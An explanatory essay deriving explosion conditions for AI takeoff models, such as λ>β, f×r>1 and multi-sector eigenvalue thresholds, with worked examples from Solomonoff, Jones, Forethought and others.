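# Explosion conditions and AI takeoff simulations: what can be derived without running the model

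## What takeoff simulations calculate and what an explosion condition is

AI takeoff is the period over which AI systems go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. How long it would last and whether progress would speed up depend largely on one mechanism, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Takeoff simulations are numerical models of that mechanism. A modeller writes down equations, picks starting values and has a computer step the equations forward in time to forecast how fast AI will improve. Much of the result can also be derived from short inequalities, without running the model. An explosion condition is one such inequality. It contains only the model's parameters and shows whether growth keeps accelerating.

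The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the passage relies on a step Good left implicit, in which the first machine designs a second, the second a third, and so on. Good also left out a difficulty that most modern models include, which is that each better machine may be harder to design than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the designers' ability, improvements keep coming but ever more slowly. Good in effect assumed there were no diminishing returns, and his certainty about an explosion depends on that assumption.

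Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finished without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March, but The Rundown AI (2026), in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, cautioned that the mix of tasks had also changed.

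The feedback loop can run through chips as well as software, but it is faster through software. Developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Many takeoff models therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware and human staff stay the same.

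However, a feedback loop accelerates growth only if output more than doubles each time input doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a system in which 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is put back in as input. Inputs then grow by 2 in 200, or 1%. If 400 units of input yield 40 of output, growth is still 1%, so the system grows exponentially. If instead 400 units yield 80, and 800 yield 320, growth climbs to 2% and then 4%.

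### The law that most of the models share

Most takeoff models put the loop into one equation, or into several equations built around it. Write S for the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a unit of computing power yields, and E for research effort. Then:

rate of progress in S = k × E^λ × S^(1−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles monthly progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5, because teams try the same ideas or wait for one another.

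The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as S rises. At β = 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage shrinks as S grows. Above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too. Some papers use φ = 1 − β, which is positive when earlier discoveries help later research and negative when they hinder it.

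The law comes from growth economics. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many earlier models did not fit the record of industrialised countries, because in those models growth speeds up as the number of researchers rises, and actual growth had not. His modified version became the equation above, with the economy's stock of ideas in place of S.

The best-known illustration of β is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2010, but *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) reports that by the end of that period, doubling chip density took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. If S is chip density and E is research effort, dividing the equation for the growth of S by S gives a percentage growth rate of k × E^λ × S^(−β). For that rate to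 stay constant, E^λ must rise in proportion to S^β. Effort doubled a little over four times while density doubled about twenty times, so with λ = 1, β is about 4/20, or 0.2, which is the figure Jones gives. Jones estimates a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole. How quickly ideas get harder to find evidently varies a great deal between fields, and neither estimate is for AI software.

In Jones's economy the researchers are people, and their number does not depend on how good the software is. In a takeoff model AI does the research, so research effort is the computing hardware devoted to research multiplied by S. Effort therefore rises whenever S does, which creates the feedback loop. Substituting this into the law, with hardware held constant, gives S an exponent of 1 + λ − β on the right-hand side. The explosion condition is that λ exceeds β. Modellers usually state it as r > 1, where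 r = λ/β is the returns to research. (Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.) As Chan and colleagues put it, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

The law accounts for diminishing returns, through λ and β, but leaves out other factors that Chan and colleagues say could slow the loop. These include limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that takes time, such as training runs of three months or more. Adding terms for these factors soon makes the equations awkward to solve on paper, which is the best reason for using a computer.

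### From the law to a forecast

A simulation of the basic law takes very little code. The modeller chooses values for λ, β and k and sets S to 1. The program then calculates the progress made over the next month, adds it to S, raises research effort to match, and repeats this for each following month. It also records dates, such as the first month in which progress is ten times as fast as today.

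Nobody knows λ or β exactly, so modellers often choose a range for each instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws a random value from each range, runs the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. If growth explodes in 600 of 1,000 runs, the model's probability of an explosion is 60%, and those 600 runs give a spread of explosion dates. The 60% depends on the modeller's judgement in choosing the ranges. A modeller who thought research teams duplicated more of each other's work would have chosen a lower range for λ and got a lower probability.

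An exercise like this can answer four separate questions:

- Does growth explode, in the sense that its percentage rate keeps rising?
- When does it reach some milestone? In the extreme case the milestone is infinity itself, which the equations can reach at a finite date; Ord calls this singular growth.
- How far does AI get by a given date?
- With what probability does any of this happen?

Published claims about takeoff address one or another of these four questions. Chan and colleagues address "when" by calculating that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years, given an r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks. Forethought addresses "whether" by giving roughly even odds that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress. Its researchers reached those odds by judgement rather than random sampling, after adjusting estimates of r for such things as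 limited computing power for experiments and ending up around 1 or slightly higher. So at least one of the four questions can be answered roughly without a simulation. It is less obvious which of the others can be, and a case from 1985 is a good place to start.

### Solomonoff's date

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, asked what would happen to computing costs once machines did the work of computer scientists. Ord gives a simplified version of his argument. Suppose AI supplies the labour that keeps Moore's law going. Each doubling of computing speed then doubles the speed of the artificial researchers, and so halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and the total is

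2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The sum is finite because the time remaining always equals the length of the doubling just completed, with 2 years left after the first doubling, 1 year after the second and half a year after the third. This is the case λ = 1 and β = 0 of the shared law. The calculation is enough to determine "whether", "when" and "how far", since S after t years is 4/(4 − t), which is twice the starting level after two years, four times after three, and sixteen times after three and three quarters. It doesn't give a probability, because every input is a single number.

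If we add diminishing returns back in, using the β of 0.2 that Jones found for Moore's law, each doubling takes about 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%. The series becomes 2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + …, and its total rises from 4 years to 4.7. With β = 1, every doubling takes 2 years, so the total is infinite and there is no explosion date.

Simulating the same example on a computer can be less accurate than solving it by hand. The table compares the exact formula, for β = 0, with a simple simulation that updates S every six months.

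| Years elapsed | S, exact | S, stepped every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.74 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 3.67 |
| 4 | infinite | 5.36 |

The simulation passes a sixteenfold gain only in the second half of its fifth year, about a year late. Shorter steps shrink the error, but no fixed step length removes it, because S stays finite after any finite number of steps. Ord thinks this matters beyond programming, because real improvements to AI also arrive in steps that take time, so the smooth equation may be more misleading than the simulation.

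Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually used a slightly richer model. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. The artificial part grows as people spend money on machines, at a rate R, and each dollar buys more as computing gets cheaper. The cost of computing in turn falls at a speed proportional to c, set so that a community of constant size would halve it every four years. The two assumptions combine into

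rate of growth of c = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, where A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Because c appears squared, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. That date is the integral of 1/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 upwards, which has a standard solution. If R is 1, a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after 4.5 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.0 years, and at a hundredth 21.4. (Solomonoff's printed figures are 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51.) Changing R moves the date by about 17 years across these three cases, even though R is not part of the explosion condition.

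Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are ceasing to hold. He concluded from his middle case that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within about 11 years. In his equation, c passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the equation supports the milestone almost as firmly as the infinity.

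In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested that the real process might go faster. He thought a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than two people talking. That amounts to a λ above 1, whereas most takeoff models put λ at 1 or below, on the assumption that parallel researchers hinder one another. He was less sure that computing would keep getting cheaper. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

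## The basic condition for one self-improving technology

The shared law can be solved by hand for any constant λ and β, not only for Solomonoff's values. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, H, research effort is H × S, and the law becomes

rate of progress in S = k × H^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by S turns the absolute rate into a percentage growth rate. It also helps to choose units in which S = 1 on the day AI takes over the research, because k × H^λ is then simply the growth rate on that day, written g. The result is

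growth rate of S = g × S^c, where c = λ − β.

Growth accelerates if and only if c is above zero. When S rises by 1%, the same hardware does 1% more research, which raises the growth rate by about λ%. The next improvement also becomes harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by about β%. For any positive β, the condition c > 0 is equivalent to r > 1. At β = 0, the ratio λ/β is undefined, but the condition on c still applies (c equals 1 in Solomonoff's example).

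Neither k nor H appears in c. Doubling a lab's hardware once multiplies g by 2^λ and makes the lab reach every milestone sooner, but it does not turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same threshold without assuming a particular equation. They use the elasticity of the rate of progress in S, which is the percentage by which that rate rises when S rises by 1%. If the elasticity is greater than 1, the growth rate of S increases with S, and progress accelerates with no increase in outside inputs. In the shared law, the elasticity is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Their condition applies at a given moment, so it can hold one year and fail the next if λ or β changes.

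### Counting in doublings

r can also be defined without exponents, as the number of times S doubles each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. The hardware starts out running one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers.

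Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress continues but slows, and r is about 0.63. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to 8 months in total, and r is about 1.7. Since the workforce doubles every time, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows if it grows by more.

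The link to λ/β comes from rearranging the law so that S is on one side and effort on the other. Each month's work then adds an amount proportional to E^λ to S^β. With λ = 1, doubling cumulative effort (counting the effort that built the starting level) doubles S^β, so S itself doubles 1/β times. With λ below 1, S doubles λ/β times, but only if effort has been growing at a steady rate. A thousand researcher-years crammed into one year produce less progress than the same thousand spread over ten, so the result also depends on when the effort was made. This is one reason to use the separate exponents, rather than their ratio, when working out dates.

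### The exact solution

The equation for the growth of S says how long each small gain takes. Adding up those times, from the starting level of 1 to some higher level X, gives

years to reach an X-fold gain = (1 − X^(−c)) / (c × g)

When c is zero, the formula becomes (ln X)/g, the time X-fold growth takes at an ordinary exponential rate. When c is positive, X^(−c) approaches zero as X rises, so even an infinite gain takes 1/(c × g) years. When c is negative, any finite gain takes a finite time, but an infinite gain is never reached.

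Solving the formula for S gives its level after t years, (1 − c × g × t)^(−1/c). The growth rate at that date is g/(1 − c × g × t), so in an explosion it has doubled halfway to the date when S becomes infinite. Each doubling of S takes 2^(−c) times as long as the one before. With Solomonoff's values of c = 1 and g = ¼, each doubling takes half as long as the one before and S becomes infinite after four years, which matches his results.

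The table shows how much the number of years needed for different gains depends on c. It assumes that g is 5 a year in natural-log units, so S doubles about every seven weeks at first. That is consistent with Forethought's rough estimate of a month or two for the period just after automation.

| Gain in S | c = −0.1 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
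| 1-million-fold | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 1-trillion-fold | 29.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| infinite | never | never | 2.0 |

With λ = 1, these columns correspond to r of about 0.91, 1 and 1.11, differences far too small for anyone to measure currently. They hardly matter for a tenfold gain, which takes about half a year in all three cases. For a millionfold gain, the slowing case takes four times as long as the accelerating one. As a rule of thumb, c starts to matter a great deal once c × ln X is about ±1. Since ln 1,000,000 is 13.8, a c of ±0.07 is enough for a millionfold gain.

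c equals λ × (1 − 1/r), so it depends on λ as well as r. Forethought gives two illustrations in which the first doubling takes a month. In the first, r = 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, so improvement can be large even when r is below one. In the second, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, which corresponds to r = 3, and all the doublings fit into 81 days. Both illustrations leave out the duplication of work among parallel researchers, which amounts to setting λ = 1. With λ = 0.5 and the same r of 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last and the 81 days become 145.

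Simulating this one equation with constant parameters gives no result that the formula doesn't already give. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive their program from the same law, which economists call the semi-endogenous growth model. Their main inputs are the initial speed-up of software progress from automation, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, the distance to the ultimate limits of software, and r. The initial speed-up, applied to today's pace, gives g, while r and the diminishing returns give c. Only the distance to the limits takes the calculation beyond the formula, because r falls as software approaches them.

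Drawing the parameters at random does not change this. If g = 5, for example, S grows a millionfold within two years exactly when c is above about 0.05. The probability of that growth is the share of draws in which λ exceeds β by more than about 0.05, which can be counted in a spreadsheet.

### When AI does only part of the research

Full automation is an extreme case, and the algebra extends easily to a weaker one. Suppose AI does a fixed share f of the research while a constant number of people do the rest. The simplest assumption about how the two combine is unit substitution (σ = 1), under which 1% more AI work raises total research effort by f%. Effort then grows as S^f instead of S. The exponent c becomes f × λ − β, and growth accelerates if

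f × r > 1.

The time formula still holds with the new c. At r = 2, AI must do more than half the research before growth accelerates on its own, and at r = 1.2 it must do more than 83%. If r is 1 or less, no degree of automation is enough. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the three columns of the table above correspond to automated shares of 40%, 50% and 60%. For the same initial growth rate, raising the share from 40% to 60% cuts the time to a millionfold gain from 6 years to 1.5. A rising f can also speed up progress by itself, even with f × r below 1, but that speed-up ends when f stops rising.

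There is no obvious way to measure f, because there is no natural way to count research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from budgets. If a lab divides its spending to get the most research for its money, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. f is then roughly the share of the research budget spent on running AI models to do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share.

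They also try a more direct estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks. On their reading of past data, one more point on the index takes about 15% more effective training compute, which can come from better algorithms as well as more chips. At r = 1, the loop therefore breaks even if a model that is one point better raises research productivity by 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the increase has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. That puts f × r at about 0.6, below the threshold, though they also see evidence that the figure has been rising. The 9% estimate is the weakest part of the calculation because it rests on reported gains, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. METR (2026), the AI evaluation group where two of the authors work, calls the effect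 of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, states the condition in language that recalls epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. He defines a "recursive reproduction number",

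R_AI = χ × a / σ,

and shows that small gains in research capability compound from one development cycle to the next when it is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. Here a is how strongly a gain in capability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost on the way. The fraction χ is the part that survives testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (This σ has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution. Burtsev also uses r and β for other things.)

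Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of the factor by which the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, which makes it close to ln S. In terms of ln S, the shared law has a feedback strength of f × λ and a rate of hardening of β, so the reproduction number R_AI is f × λ/β, or f × r. With constant parameters, R_AI therefore gives the same explosion condition as the shared law. If the loop has no delay, the speeds also agree, because Burtsev's small gains compound at a rate of c × g a year and the time to infinity is 1/(c × g) years.

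If two labs follow the same equation and one is a month ahead, it stays a month ahead, but the ratio between their software levels depends on how much software improves in a month at that point. The ratio grows if growth is accelerating and shrinks if growth is slowing. Burtsev stresses that the threshold does not depend on the baseline pace of research, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. For example, the formula implies that a lab with g = 5 and c = −0.1 gains a thousandfold in two years, while a lab with g = 0.5 and c = +0.1 takes ten years, even though only the second lab's growth is accelerating.

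The threshold depends only on the product of χ and a, but separating them points to something labs could measure. A highly autonomous research system has a low χ if most of its results fail evaluation, while a lab that keeps many people involved can have a high χ if they check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently. Burtsev also lets the hardening rate vary with capability and adds a delay before an improvement feeds back into the loop. The delay slows the compounding but doesn't change the threshold.

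Burtsev's framework adds a new treatment of several labs that learn from one another. If each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from the other's, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1 and do. An estimate of f × r for a single company could therefore be below 1 while the field as a whole is above it, although data on the whole field already include some of this borrowing. Burtsev's own numbers don't help establish whether the field is above 1, because he chose them to show different kinds of behaviour and says that existing evidence does not determine them.

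### Whether human-era parameters apply to AI researchers

The algebra is not in dispute, but applying it requires a doubtful premise, that λ and β are constants that can be estimated from the history of human research and will keep the same values when AI does the work. A good deal depends on this premise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, includes a runaway feedback loop among its background assumptions and describes it as plausible "based on research on economic growth models".

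We can estimate r from history in the same way that Jones estimates β for Moore's law. If software S and research effort E have both grown at steady percentage rates, r is the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of E. Forethought treats automated research as a special case of this relationship, in which the workers are AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this requires combining human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure of effort, and assuming that effort improves algorithms in the same way whatever it is made of. They adopt the assumption because it lets them use the historical data, but note that the steady growth behind the estimate may not last once AI feeds back strongly into its own development.

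The answer depends on what counts as effort. The figures they collect include a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of training algorithms, growth in lab staff of two to three times a year, and growth in the total stock of AI chips of 3.3 times a year. If effort means staff alone, and staff doubles each year, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort is one third staff and two thirds compute, roughly the split that one study found in the cost of training models, r is about 1.07. In a software explosion, hardware stays fixed while AI labour grows, so only the staff third of effort responds to S, and f × r is about 0.36. But if better software also proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, all of effort responds to S and the figure returns to 1.07. The same data therefore give values from 0.36 to 1.6, on both sides of the threshold. These are illustrations, not estimates of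 r, but they show that the carry-over premise can decide the result. They also assume unit substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* considers the less favourable possibility that labour and compute are complements.

Forethought raises another problem with β. Past researchers worked with ever more compute, and may have kept finding easy improvements that only became available at each new scale. A software explosion on fixed hardware would have no new scales to explore, so progress could get harder much faster than it has in the past. Forethought replies that AI researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers could also move to methods that need little compute, such as better prompting and better software around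 the model. Forethought still halves its best guess for r, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, to allow for fixed hardware. The size of this adjustment is a judgement that historical data can't confirm, because the hardware never stopped growing.

λ may also fall as the research workforce grows. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory owner can always double output by doubling every input and repeating the same process, but doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, since a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell thinks models of technological progress have left out how far research can be divided, coordinated and recombined. If that capacity is limited, λ should decline with scale. With β = 0.6, a fall in λ from 0.8 to 0.5 takes r from 1.33 to 0.83 and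 ends the acceleration, even though ideas have become no harder to find.

The historical record gives little evidence of how λ changes as research effort grows, because it covers such a narrow range. American programming jobs rose about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. In the fully automated model, a millionfold gain in S on fixed hardware means a millionfold rise in research effort, and nobody has observed λ over a range like that. Machines might share ideas better than people do, as Solomonoff hoped, which would raise λ. But copies of a single model might also be more likely than people to have the same idea at the same time, which would lower it.

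Forethought defends constant parameters by arguing that easier ideas tend to come first and that each idea improves software by some proportion, which together would give roughly the pattern the law describes. It also cites experience curves, in which costs tend to fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. These have held for transistors and solar panels for decades and over several orders of magnitude. But experience curves mostly concern production, not research, and Forethought concedes that most of its evidence is indirect and that a mistake here could overturn its analysis. Its companion account of accelerating progress includes a case that a constant exponent fits badly. From the year 0, when there were about 200 million people, successive doublings of the human population took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. With a constant c, doubling times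 would shrink by the same factor each time, but here the factors range from 0.21 to 0.67. A formula fitted to the first two intervals would have predicted the later doublings far too late.

If λ and β drift slowly, the formula still works well over a limited stretch. This is enough for some purposes, since an acceleration that lasted only through a thousandfold increase would still matter. But it is not enough to support the infinite row of the table, and probably not the trillionfold row either.

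The remaining premise is that a more intelligent model can be counted as more copies of the old one, since the law measures only the amount of research work. Forethought does this by definition, counting a capability gain as a doubling of S if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. Ord objects that such a model describes a "labour explosion" and does not model an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent at every point, and the best course presumably combines more labour with more intelligence.

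Some estimates weakly support Ord's view. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Combined with their estimate of how capability responds to better algorithms, this implies that a 1% gain in training efficiency, used to make a more capable model, helps research about as much as 1–2% more copies. If so, using software gains to improve quality is at least as good as using them to increase quantity, and the f × r condition is slightly too strict. The evidence is weak because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

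The lower bound can also fail. Only the capabilities that help improve algorithms feed back into S, and those may be a narrow set, such as solving optimisation problems where a program can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe how S could accelerate while AI's other abilities and its effects on the economy did not. The condition would be satisfied, but anyone who read S as a measure of general intelligence would overestimate AI's progress.

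Cunningham and colleagues propose getting around the carry-over problem by measuring the feedback directly. They do not think anyone yet understands how human and AI researchers differ or how research output depends on intelligence, but the condition depends only on how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have a better model. A lab could estimate part of this effect with a randomised trial, giving some teams a more capable model than others and comparing their progress. The trial would replace the guess about f with a measurement made on AI systems, though r would still have to be inferred from the past.

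## Conditions when software, chips and the economy feed one another

The conditions so far hold computing hardware fixed, which is a poor assumption over more than a year or two. AI that can improve software can also help design chips, and if it raises output across the economy, there is more money to buy chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, derives the condition under which these feedback loops produce an explosion. It extends the shared law to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The condition is again an inequality, and several loops can meet it together even if each would fade out alone, much as Burtsev's two labs could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain separately.

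### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest case has two technologies, each of which helps research on the other but not on itself. Let S be software, as before, and let Q be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then:

growth rate of S = g₁ × Q^x × S^(−β₁)

growth rate of Q = g₂ × S^y × Q^(−β₂)

The exponents x and y are the spillovers. If chips get 1% better, software grows x% faster, and if software gets 1% better, chips improve y% faster. β₁ and β₂ are the diminishing returns in each technology. Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the diminishing returns:

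x × y > β₁ × β₂

To see why, suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.2 and x = y = 0.5, and software gets 1% better than it would otherwise have been. Chip progress speeds up by 0.5%, and chips pull ahead of their old path until they are 2.5% better, when the extra difficulty (0.2 × 2.5%) cancels the boost. Those better chips speed up software progress by 1.25%, and software gains a further 1.25% before its own extra difficulty cancels that boost. The initial 1% gain in software has led to a 1.25% gain, so the next round is bigger than the last. If β₂ were 0.3, the second gain would be only 0.83%, and the gains would die away.

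Because the condition multiplies the two spillovers, a strong one can make up for a weak one, but not for one that is zero. If better software speeds up chip design but nobody buys the better chips for software research, x is zero and there is no explosion, however large y is. The condition doesn't depend on the units. Measuring software by the square of S, for example, halves both y and β₁, which doesn't change whether the inequality holds.

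### The 2019 version and its faulty proof

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) had already applied a version of this condition to an economy with a stock of machines and a stock of ideas. Ideas raise output, part of the output pays for more machines, and machines do part of the research that yields new ideas. The diminishing return on machines equals the share of production tasks that people still do, because extra machines help less when some of the work still needs people. The spillover from machines to ideas equals the share of research tasks that machines do. If AI does half the tasks in both production and research, and the diminishing return on ideas is also 0.5, growth explodes when 1% more ideas raises output by more than 0.5%.

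Full automation is therefore not necessary, but the required level of automation is high if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Jones estimates for the US economy, where β is about 3. Suppose 1% more ideas raises output by 1%, and AI does the same share f of the tasks in production and in research. The condition becomes f > 3 × (1 − f), so f must exceed 75%.

The condition is correct, but its published proof was not. The proof multiplied the growth rates of the two stocks together and used a chain of inequalities to conclude that the growth rate of ideas exceeds the stock of ideas raised to the power (G − 1)/2, where G is the product of the spillovers divided by the product of the diminishing returns. Any positive power is enough for singular growth, so this bound would have completed the proof. Philip Trammell found that the last step was wrong and supplied a correct proof.

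The bound can be false. Suppose machines do half the production tasks and 90% of the research tasks, the diminishing return on ideas is 0.3, and 1% more ideas raises output by 0.5%. G is then 3, so the bound implies that the growth rate of ideas rises at least in proportion to the stock. Solving the two equations directly shows that it rises only as the stock to the power 0.21. Growth still reaches infinity at a finite date, because 0.21 is above zero, but speeds calculated from the bound would be badly wrong.

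Trammell's proof was long, and Charles Jones suspected that a shorter one existed. In Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, he published one that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had written in a conversation the previous month. It has three steps:

1. Replace each stock with a power of itself, chosen so that its own diminishing returns vanish from its equation. The transformed stock of machines then grows by an amount that depends only on ideas, and the transformed stock of ideas by an amount that depends only on machines.
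2. Combine the two equations to eliminate machines. This leaves one inequality, in which the yearly increase in transformed ideas is at least a constant times their level raised to some power.
3. Add up the time that ideas take to pass every level, as in the exact solution for a single technology. The total is finite if the power is above 1, and the power is above 1 exactly when G is.

The proof covers depreciation only in a short remark, but the remark is correct. Depreciation removes a fixed percentage of the machines each year, and accelerating investment eventually exceeds that loss. Jones had included the condition in his prompt, so the model contributed only the argument for it.

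Analytic results need checking as much as programs do. Trammell reviewed the 2019 chapter for The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of signed public evaluations. He reported that the version on one author's website already corrected five mistakes, and he found five more. None of them overturned a central conclusion, but he thought they made unchecked results harder to trust. Here, a few lines of code that stepped the two equations forward would have exposed the false bound.

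He also thought the chapter understated its result. As AI's share of production tasks approaches 100%, diminishing returns on machines disappear, and the condition holds however quickly ideas get harder to find. So in this model, AI that could do every task in production and research would always produce singular growth, which the chapter never quite states.

### The general rule

With more than two sectors there are many feedback loops, so multiplying spillovers pair by pair no longer works. Davidson and colleagues' general rule is that an explosion requires the largest eigenvalue of a feedback matrix to exceed one.

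The matrix has a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which the row's sector eventually improves if the column's sector improves by 1%. It equals the spillover divided by the diminishing return in the row's sector. In the example above, the entry for the effect of chips on software is 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the entry for the effect of software on chips is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Multiplying the matrix by a set of gains gives the gains they produce after one round.

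The proportions between the gains usually change from one round to the next, but for one particular mix they stay the same, and every gain is multiplied by the same number, the largest eigenvalue. In the example, that mix is a 1% gain in software and a 2.24% gain in chips, which lead to gains of 1.12% and 2.5% in the next round. The eigenvalue is 1.12, the square root of 0.5 × 2.5. If it is above one, each round of gains is larger than the last and growth explodes. For two sectors, this condition is the same as the product rule.

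### The calibrated formula

Davidson and colleagues put numbers on a version with four sectors: software research, hardware research, general research (everything else that raises the economy's productivity) and the production of goods and services. Write f for the share of a sector's work that AI does. Growth explodes if

f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general) + f(output) > 1

The condition is simple because all the feedback passes through the total amount of work that AI can do, which is the product of spending on chips, computing power per dollar, and the software level S. Suppose this total rises by 1%. Effort in software research rises by f(software)%, and software eventually improves by r times that percentage, where r is the returns to research from the previous section. Hardware research works the same way with its own r. Output rises by f(output)% directly and a little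 more through general research, and if a constant fraction of output goes on chips, spending on chips rises by the same percentage as output. These gains all multiply AI's capacity for work, so their percentages add, and the loop amplifies itself if they total more than 1%. The largest eigenvalue is the sum on the left of the formula.

The coefficients are therefore mostly estimates of r:

- Software has an r of 1. The main evidence for that figure is a study of chess programs.
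- The 5 for hardware is 1 divided by 0.2, Jones's β for Moore's law.
- The 0.53 for general research is about what one gets from the r of 0.32 that goes with his estimate for the US economy, after dividing by labour's share of income, roughly 0.6. The division allows for the extra buildings and machinery that a more productive economy can afford.
- Output has a coefficient of 1 because of the assumption that chip spending rises in proportion to output.

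If hardware and the rest of the economy are held fixed, only the software term is left, and the formula reduces to f × r > 1.

All the paper's thresholds follow by division.

| Where AI does part of the work | Calculation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 1 / 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 / 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Software research and output | 1 / 2 | 50% |
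| Software research, with the other three sectors at 5% | 1 − 0.05 × 6.53 | 67% |

The 13% is much lower than the 75% for an economy of machines and ideas. Most of the difference comes from software and chips, which improve with much less research effort than the economy as a whole. Without the software and chip terms, the formula gives 65%.

If AI did all the software research and 5% of the work in the other three sectors, the sum would be 1.33. Davidson and colleagues' simulation of this case reaches a singularity within six years. The formula alone shows that the singularity will eventually happen.

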